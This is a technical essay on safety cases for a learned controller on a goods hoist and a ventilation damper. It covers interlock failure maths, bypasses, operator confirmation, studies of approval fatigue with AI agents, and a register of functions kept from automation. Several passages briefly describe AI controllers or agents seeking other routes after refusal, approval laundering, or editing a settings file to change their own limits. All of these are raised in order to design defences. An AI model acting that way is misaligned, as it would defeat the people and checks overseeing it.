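If the learned controller makes 0.1 unsafe requests a year, or one in every 200,000 requests, the low-demand formula multiplies this rate by PFDavg:

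0.1 × 0.0088 = about 0.0009 unsafe releases a year

That is less than one in 1,000 years. If a worse model makes one unsafe request in every 1,000, there are 20 a year, and the same multiplication gives 0.175 unsafe releases a year, or about one every six years. That rate is impossible if the site repairs the interlock after each accident, because each unsafe release then requires a new interlock failure, and the interlock fails only about 0.0175 times a year, or once in 57 years.

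King, in *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode*, gives a formula that covers both cases. If *D* is the number of demands a year, with λ and *T* also measured in years, the accident rate *H* is

*H* = λ × (1 − e^(−*DT*/2))

The bracket is the probability that at least one demand arrives within half a test interval, which is the average time between a failure and the next test. *H* is close to *D* × PFDavg when *D* is small, and approaches λ when *D* is large because the bracket approaches 1. An IEC technical report uses the same equation, according to Analog Devices' *Why 'Hazardous Event Rate' Matters*.

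| Unsafe requests a year | Low-demand formula | King's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.007 |
| 5 | 0.044 | 0.016 |
| 20 | 0.175 | 0.0175 |

King's formula assumes every failure happens midway between tests. Averaging over the whole year lowers the last figure slightly, to about 0.017. The worse model makes 200 times as many unsafe requests but causes only about 20 times as many unsafe releases, because the interlock's failure rate limits them.

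The worse model also changes which integrity measure applies. At 0.1 demands a year, the interlock's PFDavg of 0.0088 is in the range for SIL 2. At 20 a year, the relevant measure for the same interlock is its rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour, which is in the range for SIL 1. A safety case that states "SIL 2 interlock" without a limit on the demand rate could therefore become false when engineers retrain the model.

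The product from the overall argument, 20,000 × *p* × *c* × *i*, has the same weakness. It treats the interlock's misses as independent, but a contact that has stuck shut will usually stay stuck. The product works when unsafe requests are rare. For a protections-only case, in which the model might request anything, a better estimate for this interlock is 0.0175 unsafe releases a year, assuming the check stops no unsafe requests. A limit of 100 requests a day would barely change this estimate, because even with only 20 unsafe requests a year, one would usually arrive after the contact sticks and before the next test.

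That estimate also assumes that the first accident reveals the fault and that someone repairs it before the hoist runs again. The hospital in Tyler kept using its Therac-25 for the rest of the day after the first overdose there. If the hoist's operators did the same, one stuck contact could allow several unsafe releases.

Engineers who apply the low-demand formula at high demand err on the side of caution. In King's example from the oil and gas industry, a pressure safety function faced about 22 demands a year. The low-demand calculation gave SIL 2, but the correct one showed that the cheaper SIL 1 was enough. His small samples from specialists suggested that up to 10% of safety functions in process plants operate at high demand.

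The boundary of one demand a year is a convention that Lundteigen and Rausand question. A definition in IEC's data dictionary also limits low demand to twice the frequency of proof tests. With a test every five years, the limit would be 0.4 demands a year. Analog Devices' *Hardware Reliability Metrics* describes an anomaly at the one-a-year boundary, where the reliability required of a device with a 20-year life and no proof tests becomes about ten times stricter when demands fall from 1.01 a year to 0.99. An author whose hoist is near the boundary should calculate the accident rate directly rather than rely on the grade.

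### When two interlocks fail together

A second interlock in series with the first should make a loss of protection much less likely. If each has the failure rate used above and they fail independently, the probability that both are in a failed state is about (λ*T*)² ÷ 3, or 0.0001, which is 86 times lower than the probability for one interlock.

But the same damp, power surge or careless electrician can disable both. Engineers often estimate this with the beta factor, β, which is the fraction of a device's failures that have a shared cause and disable all the devices together. The result for two interlocks is

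PFDavg = ((1 − β)λ*T*)² ÷ 3 + βλ*T* ÷ 2

With β at 10%, this comes to about 0.00096, which is only nine times better than one interlock. Shared causes account for 91% of it. A third identical interlock would make little difference, because the shared part would stay the same.

Reducing β is therefore usually more useful than adding copies of the same device. HSE recommends diverse technology, independent utilities, separate maintenance and test procedures, and physical separation. On the hoist, one gate contact could be mechanical and the other magnetic, each with its own cable and tested by different people. Two relays from the same batch in the same damp cabinet would share many causes of failure.

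Sharing a sensor between the interlock and the learned controller is more dangerous than the beta factor suggests. If both use one gate switch and it sticks in the "shut" position, that one failure can both create a demand on the interlock and disable it. At 55 releases a day, an accident could follow within hours.

If the shared switch fails this way at 10⁻⁶ an hour, half the rate assumed for the whole interlock, this cause alone could produce about 0.009 unsafe releases a year from the hoist. That is ten times the total calculated for the good model. Lundteigen and Rausand illustrate the usual remedy with a storage tank that has one level sensor, logic unit and valve to control filling, and a separate set to prevent overflow.

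The learned controller's computer must also be unable to change the interlock. Relays have no settings that a network can reach, but a safety-rated controller usually has a port for programming and diagnostics. If that port is on the learned controller's network, faulty or malicious software could change a time limit or switch off a condition. To prevent this, the site can send requests to the interlock over a single pair of wires, keep the programming port disconnected in normal use, and send status out through a one-way link.

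### Proof tests and bypasses

The figure of 0.0088 assumes a perfect annual test. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* explains that such calculations typically assume that the test reveals every undetected dangerous failure and that someone repairs it within a specified time. If a technician tests the hoist's gate contact by pressing it with a finger, they will find a stuck contact but not a bent lever between the gate and the contact. Opening the gate and requesting a release with the hoist unloaded tests both the contact and the lever.

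Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime* gives a formula for imperfect tests. If *C* is the fraction of dangerous failures that the test can reveal and *L* is the device's lifetime,

PFDavg = *C*λ*T* ÷ 2 + (1 − *C*)λ*L* ÷ 2

With annual tests that reveal 90% of failures and a lifetime of 20 years, the interlock's PFDavg rises from 0.0088 to 0.025, taking it out of the range for SIL 2. The 10% of failures that the tests miss account for more than two-thirds of the new value because they stay hidden for so long.

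More frequent tests help most when demands are rare. Monthly tests would make unsafe releases 12 times rarer with the good model, but would only reduce them from 0.0175 to about 0.010 a year with the worse model. When demands are frequent, it is better to have the hoist test itself. A gate opens on every delivery, so a monitoring circuit can confirm each time that the gate contact has opened, and block the next release if it hasn't.

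A bypass is a deliberate way around an interlock, such as a wire across the gate contact that lets a technician move the hoist with a gate open. A bypass that lasts just over three days a year doubles the time without protection from 77 hours to 154. If it lasts a full week, the expected number of unsafe releases during that week is 0.38 for the model that makes 20 unsafe requests a year, about 22 times the figure for a whole year with the interlock in place.

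Repairs have the same effect if work continues without protection. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate this for a pair of devices, each with half the hoist interlock's failure rate and a repair time of one month. Hidden failures in both devices leave the equipment unprotected for 0.0026% of the time. If technicians disconnect both devices whenever they repair one, and the equipment keeps running, repairs add 0.146%, which is 57 times as much as hidden failures cause. Stopping the equipment in a safe state during repairs eliminates this added unprotected time.

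The hoist's safety case should therefore require the learned controller to be disconnected before anyone bypasses the interlock, so that only a technician can move the load. A key switch is better than a loose wire because the key can't be removed while the bypass is on. The bypass should also end automatically after a set time and turn on a light at every gate. Leveson describes newer safety-critical systems that let operators turn off alarms without any indication, so a new operator would not know they were off. A log should record the reason for each bypass, when it started and ended, and the test that followed. The learned controller must not decide who may authorise a bypass or reset a tripped interlock.

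Frequent bypasses can be a sign of a badly designed interlock. If a loose gate rattles and stops the hoist ten times a day, staff have a strong reason to bridge the contact. Repairing the gate is safer than relying on them to put up with the trips. False trips can also be dangerous. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a railway signalling failure that forces staff to control trains manually, which makes them more likely to send two trains into the same section.

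### What an interlock lets through

The hoist's interlock allows the brake to release whenever the motor is holding and the gates are shut, even if the release is wrong for another reason. The controller could still deliver solvent to the wrong floor, or release and reapply the brake until its linings overheat. The runtime check limits the number and length of releases to prevent overheating, but those limits are lost if the check fails. If overheating is a serious hazard, the interlock needs a temperature switch on the brake. An interlock that only blocks releases also can't perform an action the controller fails to request, such as opening the damper after a spill.

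Conditions that the interlock doesn't sense are harder to handle, because someone has to think of them first. According to Leveson and Turner, most computer-related accidents have come from errors in requirements, such as omissions and mishandled conditions, rather than from coding errors. Even after six overdoses and several rounds of review, a new safety analysis of the Therac-25 in June 1987 found four potentially hazardous subsystems, including the beam shutoff mechanism, that AECL's existing correction plan didn't cover.

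A load leaning against the hoist's shaft wall is hard for an interlock to detect reliably. A light beam across the gap between the goods and the wall could detect some leaning loads, but a dirty lens would cause false trips, and a load could lean at a point the beam doesn't cross. The worker who stacked the goods may be able to see the problem, but the site still has to give her a chance to check the load and a way to refuse the release.

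## When an operator must confirm a request, and how much that confirmation is worth

Operator confirmation means that a request takes effect only after a named person approves it. An operator might notice that the load is leaning against the hoist's shaft wall when the runtime check and the interlock both miss it. But confirmation adds protection only if the operator can find out something the equipment can't detect, and actually checks. The safety case must therefore specify which requests need confirmation and justify its estimate of how many unsafe requests the operator will refuse.

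### Which requests should wait for a person

Like the bounds, confirmation should restrict only movements away from the safe state, because an operator could not approve applying the brake in time to stop a falling load. Most movements away from the safe state are routine, and five conditions identify the ones that deserve an operator's attention.

| Condition | Hoist brake | Damper |
|---|---|---|
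| The action is hard to reverse | The load could tip as soon as it moves | The site is about to close for the weekend, so nobody could free a stuck plate |
| Conditions lie outside those tested | The load is heavier than any in the tests | The store holds a new solvent that evaporates faster |
| Sensors disagree | Two scales give different weights | Two vapour sensors differ by more than their normal error |
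| The runtime check or a person refused an earlier request | The controller requests another release for the same load | The controller requests a smaller closing movement |
| People may be exposed | Someone is working at the foot of the shaft | Someone is inside the store |

A program can detect some of these conditions, for example by comparing a load's weight with the heaviest load tested. It can't detect a condition that no sensor measures, and it may miss an unfamiliar combination of ordinary readings. These triggers will therefore let some unsafe requests through without anyone reviewing them.

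A refusal should affect how later requests are handled, because the controller may find another way to do the same thing. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) examines how software practitioners give permissions to AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on a computer. These agents are designed to look for another way when a person denies a request. A hoist controller has fewer alternatives, but it could request a shorter lift with the same badly stacked load. After one refusal, every release for that load should need approval until someone has restacked it.

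Confirmation protects against a bad request only if the operator has enough time and independent information to judge it. If the vapour sensor is stuck and her screen repeats its reading, she will make the same mistake as the controller. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight partner agencies, recommends training staff to check an AI system's output against other sources, including their own senses. A hoist operator needs a window into the shaft or a camera that shows it. If she has neither, asking her to confirm adds a delay and a record of approval but no protection, and the hoist should stay braked until someone has gone to look at the shaft.

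### From request to release

The confirmation screen should tell the operator what a command will do, as well as showing the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of AI agents' problems with users' files, and finds that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, often because it displayed a command without its effect on the files. For example, approving a command to run a short setup script allows whatever code the script contains, even if the command looks routine.

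A prompt that reads only "Release brake?" is uninformative. The hoist's screen should show the load, its destination, the reason this request needs approval and a live picture of the gaps around the goods. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts also show whether the user could recover from the action. It cautions that more transparency doesn't always make oversight easier, so the screen shouldn't show every reading on the site. The controller's explanation of its own request is a poor substitute for the live picture. CISA considers it an open question whether tools for explaining AI decisions are adequate for industrial equipment.

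Some requests look dangerous only alongside earlier ones. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the point that the information needed to judge an AI agent's action may lie outside the action itself. Suppose a controller repeatedly requests that a damper with no mechanical stop be closed by ten points. The ninth request in a row is identical to the first, but granting it would take the vapour concentration above the site limit. An operator who sees only "close by 10 points" has no reason to refuse. She also needs to see the damper plate's position and the concentration that the movement would lead to.

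Electrical engineers already have a way to prevent accidental commands. Under IEC 61850, an international standard for communication in electrical substations, a program can't move a switch on a protection device just by writing the desired position to it, according to WinCC OA's *IEC 61850 Control Model*. One permitted sequence is select-before-operate, in which the program selects the switch, then sends a separate command to operate it. Schneider Electric's *Control Models* explains that other devices can't operate the switch while it is selected. In the version with "enhanced security", the device also reports whether the operation succeeded.

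DNP3, another protocol for controlling remote equipment, has a similar sequence. AVEVA's *SELECT and OPERATE* describes a time limit between the two commands, which is set in the remote unit. The next request after a select must be an operate, and each unit can handle only one sequence at a time.

These rules prevent stray messages and collisions between two control rooms, but they don't require anyone to think. A program can send both commands within milliseconds. In IEC 61850's enhanced version, only the client that selected the equipment can continue the sequence, and the device rejects requests from others, as Schneider Electric's *Controls with Enhanced Security* describes. If the learned controller were that client, it could complete the sequence without the operator. A separate approval panel should therefore send both commands. On the hoist, the steps could be:

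1. The runtime check finds that a release satisfies its rules but also meets one of the five conditions, and passes the request to the panel. The brake stays on.
2. The panel selects the brake, which blocks all other requests to release it.
3. The operator looks at the load, then approves or refuses this one request.
4. If she approves, the panel sends the operate command.
5. The runtime check tests the motor, the gates and the load readings again. If they still satisfy its rules and haven't changed since she approved, it closes the request contact.
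6. The interlock lets the brake release only if its own gate and motor contacts are also closed.
7. The panel displays the result.

The second test matters because the operator approved the hoist as it was when she looked. In the next minute, a colleague might open a gate or add another box to the load. Her approval should also expire, perhaps after 30 seconds, because the sensors can't detect every change. The timer should be in the equipment that controls the brake, so that the approval still expires if the screen freezes.

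The equipment should release the brake only for the request the operator saw. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites research on "approval laundering", in which the action a user approves differs from the one the computer carries out. The panel can prevent this by storing the request and sending the stored copy, instead of accepting a new message from the controller after approval.

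If the operator doesn't answer, the hoist should treat this as a refusal and keep the brake on. Under the opposite arrangement, management by exception, the automation proceeds unless a person intervenes, so the hoist would carry out a request even if the operator were absent. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied proposals to run air traffic control this way, with aircraft choosing more of their own paths and controllers handling the exceptions.

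The log should store the request, the readings on the screen, the operator's name and answer, how long she took to answer, and the result of the second test. CISA recommends that an AI system's identity in the log be distinct from those of people and other machines. Otherwise, an investigator might not be able to tell whether a person released the brake. The answer times are useful because an operator who approves every load within a second isn't inspecting the gaps around it.

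### Fifty-five approvals a day

The simplest policy is to require approval for all 20,000 releases a year, or about 55 a day. If the hoist runs eight hours a day, the operator gets a request about every nine minutes, in addition to the hoist's alarms. For comparison, Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* cites an industry guideline that operators should get no more than one alarm every ten minutes on average in steady operation.

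Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the requests that reach the operator is unsafe in a way that only a person could see. An operator who handles 20,000 requests a year sees 20 unsafe ones, or about one every 18 days. If three operators share the work, each sees one about every 55 days. An operator who approves everything without looking is right 99.9% of the time, and in an ordinary week she gets no sign that she has stopped checking.

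The better a runtime check performs, the less practice the operator gets at finding its mistakes. If the check missed only 1 in 100 unsafe requests, she would meet one every five years.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. It is related to complacency, in which people pay less attention to a machine because it nearly always works. Both make people more prone to automation bias, which Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight, mentions by name.

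Selective confirmation should help because each request the operator sees is more likely to be unsafe. Suppose the five conditions select 400 releases a year, including 16 of the 20 unsafe ones. The operator then gets about one request a day, and 1 in 25 is unsafe. She can't refuse the other four unsafe requests because they never reach her.

Which policy is safer depends on how often the operator catches an unsafe request under each. If she catches 5% when she must approve every request, she stops one unsafe release a year and 19 go ahead. Selective confirmation stops more than that if she catches over 6.25% of the 16 she sees. But if she could catch 90% of the 20, selective confirmation would be worse even if she caught all 16. The argument for asking less often therefore depends on evidence that people check badly when a system asks them constantly.

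### How well people check

Operators can mistakenly approve a request even when it doesn't follow a long run of safe ones. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. In every descent, either the instructions contained incompatible goals or the aircraft's automation was about to carry them out inappropriately. The pilots had to consent before the automation acted.

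Pilots often failed to detect the conflict, especially under time pressure. They did particularly badly when the problem was in how the automation would carry out the instructions, and missed it most often when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attribute this to poor feedback and to how hard it was to predict what the automation would do next. Every descent contained a conflict, so fatigue from hundreds of safe requests can't explain these results. Asking less often wouldn't have helped these pilots unless the display also made the conflicts easier to see.

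The largest recent measurement comes from *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), in which Anthropic reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Claude Code is Anthropic's AI agent for programming. During a coding session, the organisers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the experiment concerned their approvals.

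Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. An automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The hoist operator would reach 50 prompts in a day.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, because it was announcing that the automated reviewer would become the default on several of its plans. The testers worked in an artificial environment, where a mistake couldn't damage their own projects. A trained hoist operator knows the equipment and understands that a bad release could kill a colleague, so she may do much better than 13.6%. But she would face far longer runs of safe requests than the testers did. The decline during a session probably applies to hoist operators better than the percentages do.

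Anthropic also reports that its users approve 97% of permission prompts. This is weaker evidence, because a high approval rate is compatible with careful checking. A perfect hoist operator would approve 99.9% of releases. The comparison with plans is more informative, because users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Plans may contain more to object to, but they also give the user something to judge, which a single command often doesn't.

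People who tire of prompts also remove them. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. The hoist's panel shouldn't offer an option like this, because using it would be equivalent to bypassing an interlock with a wire.

The idea that people check better when a system asks them less often has less support. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, divided 113 people without software backgrounds into groups, all supervising the same simulated AI assistant. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved each action individually. A second group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending information,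 deleting things and reading private data. For a third group, a model reviewed the actions.

The group with rules saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but it blocked a smaller share of the excessive actions than the group that decided on each action individually. The difference was 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. A person had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group.

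This is a reason not to assume that fewer prompts lead to better decisions. However, the groups differed in more than the number of prompts, and 18 actions leave little time for fatigue to build up. Participants also had to judge whether an action went beyond the user's request, which is harder than judging whether a load touches a wall. Nobody has shown how well selective confirmation works on a hoist, so the site would have to measure it.

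A year of operator approvals wouldn't measure the controller's safety. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep working, and not from growing trust. A record of 20,000 approvals might therefore show only how often someone pressed a button, even if engineers used it as evidence that the controller was safe or to justify relaxing its bounds.

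### What process safety allows for a person

Chemical plants have long relied on operators to respond to alarms, and their engineers assign a probability of failure to this response. HSE's *Control systems* gives 0.1 as the typical probability that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action. A probability of 0.01 may be achievable with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and with regular review. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) reports that some companies gave alarms no credit for reducing risk, while others credited them with reducing it by a factor of up to 100.

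Claiming a larger risk reduction brings stricter requirements. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* treats an alarm that reduces risk by a factor of up to ten as a low-integrity function. Above that, the sensor, the alarm, the operator and the equipment she uses together form a safety instrumented system, and the international standard for such systems applies to all of them. The operator's skill alone can't justify a claimed failure probability of 0.01 if the camera she relies on fails once in every 20 uses.

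Three process-safety consultants set out the conditions for the 0.1 figure in detail. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, accept it on expert judgement alone if four things are true:

- The operator has at least 15 minutes to detect the problem, diagnose it and act.
- She has explicit criteria and instructions.
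- A critical or emergency response doesn't involve several people.
- She gets feedback that her action worked.

If any of these is false, the site needs a calculation or data from drills. Bridges and colleagues also require the response to be independent of whatever caused the problem. Someone who has made a mistake can't count as the protection against it, because the tiredness, distraction or bad instructions that led to it may still be present. The worker who stacked the hoist's load might well see that it is leaning, but the safety case can't count that as protection, so a second person has to check the load.

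A site can easily lose the credit under Bridges and colleagues' method for calculating the failure probability. The method starts from a very low error rate and adjusts it for practice and working conditions. For an operator who practises a response once a year, the probability begins at about 0.022. Having some unclear labels doubles this, and a 12-hour shift multiplies it by five, giving 0.22, which is above the 0.1 limit for credit. Monthly practice under the same conditions lowers the result to about 0.05, which would qualify.

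They prefer direct measurement to this calculation, and report 98 drills at sites in Malaysia, Canada and the US. A supervisor or engineer handed each operator a card describing an alarm and timed the response. Every operator responded correctly within the time limit. Average response times ranged from 2 to 7 minutes across tasks, and the limits ranged from 10 to 30 minutes. The drills are strong evidence that these operators respond correctly at least nine times in ten once they know about an alarm. But the card told them that something was wrong, so the drills didn't test whether they would notice. The evidence for any single task is also weak, since most tasks had only five or ten drills. An operator who fails one time in four would still pass five drills in a row 24% of the time.

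The card also distinguishes confirming a request from responding to an alarm. An alarm tells the operator that something is probably wrong, whereas a confirmation asks her to look when nearly everything is fine, so the 0.1 figure for alarms can't simply be applied to confirmations. Of the hoist's 20 unsafe requests a year, two go ahead if the operator misses 10%, but about 17 go ahead if she misses 86%, as Anthropic's testers did.

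Having an operator confirm all 55 releases a day deserves no credit in the risk calculation unless its effect has been measured on the hoist itself. Selective confirmation has a better claim to credit because the site can design it to resemble an alarm. The operator receives a specific reason for each request, such as two scales that disagree, and a written criterion, such as a visible gap on every side of the load. Time is less of a problem than on a chemical plant because the load stays safely on its brake while she decides, though she may still feel pressure from people waiting for their goods.

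The site could measure the operator's performance with planted requests, as Anthropic did. A technician would first isolate the brake so that approving a planted request releases nothing. The operator would have to refuse 29 planted requests in a row to show with 95% confidence that she misses no more than 1 in 10. Waiting for 29 real unsafe requests would take almost two years at the assumed rate, and each miss would be an unsafe release. Frequent planted requests also keep her alert, so the measured miss rate may hold only while the site continues to plant them.

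Even a proven error rate of 0.1 wouldn't make the operator's confirmation sufficient here. Of the 16 unsafe requests she sees in a year, 1.6 would still go ahead, along with the four she never sees. More than five unsafe releases a year is unacceptable, and a cage that stops the goods from leaning would reduce the risk more than any improvement to the panel.

### When a person is too slow

In its December 2025 guidance, CISA asks owners of critical infrastructure to limit active control by AI when no human is in the loop, because of safety concerns and possible delays in the AI system. It also urges caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI is changing the control logic, CISA suggests adding points where a person can intervene, triggered by safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes of state.

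An operator who must confirm a request may still act too late. The guidance covers systems from power grids to water treatment but doesn't specify how much time an operator needs or how reliable she has to be. Process-safety figures help fill this gap. Bridges and colleagues allow five minutes for deciding what to do in a simple process with an unambiguous alarm, and ten in a complex one. They also say the time allowed for the whole response should be at most half the time the hazard takes to develop.

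Only one of the damper's two hazards passes this test. If the damper is shut and vapour enters at its normal rate, the concentration takes 75 minutes to rise from the site limit to the flammable limit. An operator with an independent alarm would have about 37 minutes to respond, which is ample. After the large spill, the air becomes flammable in under five minutes, and an operator would spend all of that time deciding what to do. The vapour detector must therefore continue to open the damper.

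CISA also warns that false alarms from an AI system add to operators' mental load and can cause further mistakes, so it advises owners to compare the rate of false positives with the rate of real problems. Under selective confirmation, the hoist operator would get 24 unnecessary requests for each unsafe one. CISA also asks for failsafe mechanisms that return a process to conventional automation or manual control, and warns that staff who depend on AI may lose the skill to take over. The guidance is voluntary, so a site that adopts it still has to show that its own operators can do what the safety case requires.

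## Documenting the functions deliberately kept non-automated

With operator confirmation, the controller requests an action and a person approves or refuses it. For a few functions, the site may decide that the controller shouldn't be able to make a request at all. These non-automated functions are tasks that the site deliberately leaves to people. The site records why, and has a barrier that stops the controller from performing them.

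Sites can easily automate a function they meant to keep manual, because engineers rarely document the decision not to automate it. A wiring diagram doesn't show the wires somebody decided to leave out. Suppose technicians reset the hoist's interlock after a trip by pressing a button in a locked cabinet. The site later replaces the interlock's relays with a safety-rated programmable unit so that technicians can reset it from the office. The new unit accepts a reset from any computer on the site network, including the learned controller's. A year later, a programmer tired of complaints about delays makes the learned controller's software reset the interlock after every trip, which no written rule forbids.

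Other claims in the safety case may have depended on that missing wire. With a model that makes 20 unsafe requests a year, the interlock allowed about 0.0175 unsafe releases a year, assuming that the hoist stays stopped after an accident until someone repairs it. If the emergency stop trips the same interlock and the software restarts the hoist after an accident, a stuck gate contact can stay in service until the next annual test. The estimate then rises tenfold to 0.175 a year, although the model and the contacts are the same.

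### The register and three of its entries

Each entry in a register of non-automated functions should describe the function by its effect, not by the button that currently produces it, so that the entry still applies if an upgrade adds another way to produce the same effect. Someone other than the person responsible for the function should approve changes to it, because the responsible person might welcome a change that makes the work quicker.

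| Field | Resetting the hoist interlock | Releasing the brake with someone in the shaft | Changing the damper's bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Restoring power to the brake circuit after a trip or an emergency stop | Any release while a person is inside the shaft, including during a rescue | Moving the stop at 30%, or altering the limits of 10 points a request and one request every five minutes |
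| Reason | A trip suggests that the controller made an unsafe request and the runtime check admitted it, so neither can judge whether the hoist is fit to restart | No sensor shows exactly where the person is, and a mistake could kill | The bounds protect the store from the controller's mistakes |
| Responsible person | Duty technician | Rescue leader on shift | Ventilation engineer |
| How the controller is kept out | The reset button is in a locked cabinet, with no wire or network link to the controller | The key to the maintenance door comes from a switch in the brake circuit, and removing it cuts the power. Rescuers use a hand lever | The stop is a bolted steel block. The controller's account has no permission to change the limits in the runtime check |
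| Advice it may still give | Readings from before the trip, and likely causes once the technician has recorded her own | The load's weight and last known position, but not when to release | A monthly report of heat saved and requests refused, but no proposed limits |
| Conditions for reconsidering | A separate interlock, which the controller can't reset, prevents the same accidents | Equipment can locate a person anywhere in the shaft, and tests show that the load can't reach them | A separate device keeps vapour below the site limit whatever bounds the controller chooses |
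| Approver | Site safety manager | Site safety manager, with the staff's safety representative | Site safety manager, advised by an engineer with no responsibility for heating costs |

The entries for the reset and the bounds would stand even if a controller were better than people at those tasks. However accurately it diagnosed trips, it shouldn't reset the device that protects against its own errors. Better test scores are therefore not among the conditions for reconsidering either entry. The shaft entry exists because information is missing, so better sensors could change it.

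The shaft entry also sets a stricter rule than operator confirmation. An operator may approve a release while someone is working outside the gates at the foot of the shaft, but once anyone is inside the gates, the panel must not give the operator anything to approve.

### Instructions, permissions and missing wires

An instruction is the weakest way to exclude the controller from a function. Staff may have a rule against connecting the controller to the reset, or developers may penalise the controller in training for attempting the excluded function. Signed training records are poor evidence that staff follow a rule, and watching the work and reading the logs provides better evidence. The claim that the controller will avoid the function needs the same kind of testing as any other claim about the model. In the drone simulations by Haroon and colleagues, a penalty in training was no substitute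 for a hard override.

An access permission is stronger because other software enforces it. For example, the runtime check's computer can refuse new limits from the controller's account. The evidence should include a list of what each account can do, taken from the running system instead of the design documents. Someone should also log in as the controller and try to change the limits, both directly and through every program that accepts the controller's data. Suppose the controller can't change the damper's limits directly but can write to a settings file that the check reads when it starts. The permission would look correct, but the controller could still change the limits by editing that file, and the new limits would take effect at the next restart. Updates and shared passwords can change what an account can do, so the site has to repeat these tests.

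If the controller has no physical connection to the reset terminals, it cannot send them a command, so nothing has to refuse one. To confirm that there is no connection, someone inspects the actual cabinet, tracing every cable and looking for wireless adapters and remote-support modems. A technician then measures the reset terminals during a test that exercises all of the controller's outputs. The main risk is that an electrician later adds a wire. A label inside the cabinet with the number of the register entry would help, because the electrician may never open the safety case.

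The inspection should also cover ways around the barrier that don't involve the controller. The key protects a worker who enters the hoist shaft through the maintenance door, but someone who steps in through a loading gate doesn't take a key. If the gate swings shut behind him, the interlock again detects closed gates. Each loading gate therefore needs a latch that holds it open until someone outside releases it.

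None of these barriers stops the controller from acting through a person. If its screen recommends a reset and the technician always presses the button, the controller is in effect resetting the interlock. The Therac-25 operator in Tyler pressed the key to proceed because she was used to harmless stops. The reset entry therefore requires the technician to record a cause before seeing the controller's suggestions.

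### Methods for deciding what people should do

Engineers call the division of tasks between people and machines function allocation. The psychologist Paul Fitts published the best-known method in 1951, in a report on air traffic control. He listed the strengths of people, such as judgement and improvisation, and those of machines, such as speed and repetition. The designer gives each task to whichever has the matching strengths. This method gives conflicting answers for the interlock reset, because a machine can press the button faster but a person may be better at deciding whether to press it.

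Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Each stage can have its own level of automation. For the reset, the controller can collect the readings and help to analyse them, while the technician decides and acts. The register's advice field records this division. Designers using the model evaluate a design first by its effects on people (workload, awareness, complacency and skill), then by factors such as reliability and the consequences of errors. For the shaft entry, the consequences of an error should come first. Jamieson and Skraaning also agree with a criticism that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems.

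US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff use a fuller process to review reactor designs. The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711, 2012) calls for an applicant to identify the plant's functions, work out what each one requires, and choose one of five levels of automation for it: manual control, shared operation, operation by consent, operation by exception or fully automatic control. Reasons to automate a function include a very short response time, constant repetition and a need for great precision, while reasons to assign it to a person include a need for judgement and keeping that person involved enough to take over if necessary. By these criteria, the vapour detector should open the damper after a spill, so the register has no entry for that function.

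The NRC wants every function allocation to have a technical basis, and the analysis to be kept current until the plant is decommissioned so that engineers can consult it before modifying anything. A register of non-automated functions likewise needs a technical basis for each entry and has to be kept current. However, NUREG-0711's allocation criteria don't cover how to stop a machine from performing a function assigned to people, so the safety case has to add that.

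The main technical basis for this part of NUREG-0711 dates from 1983. In *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role* (2025), NRC staff reviewed 123 later sources to see whether it needed updating. Few mentioned Fitts's list by name, but its influence was still clear, and nearly all of those that discussed keeping people involved supported leaving people with authority over decisions. In *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About Advanced Forms*, a set of slides on the same review, Dickerson answers "Not necessarily" to whether the methods have to change. The NRC's *Research Information Letters* (2026) include a new technical basis for function allocation, but it had no publication date as of September 2026.

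In the NRC staff's review, the sources that discussed keeping people involved all favoured dynamic allocation, in which tasks move between person and machine as conditions change. This counts against a fixed register. It supports letting an operator take some lifts back from the hoist controller on a quiet day, but it doesn't justify giving the controller the reset when the technician is overloaded. A run of trips would overload her, and it would also be a sign that something is wrong with the controller.

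### Dekker and Woods's objection

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, reject dividing tasks by lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at", the phrases abbreviated in the title. They argue that automating one task also changes how people do the rest of their work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. Dekker and Woods therefore think designers should ask how people and automation can work well together.

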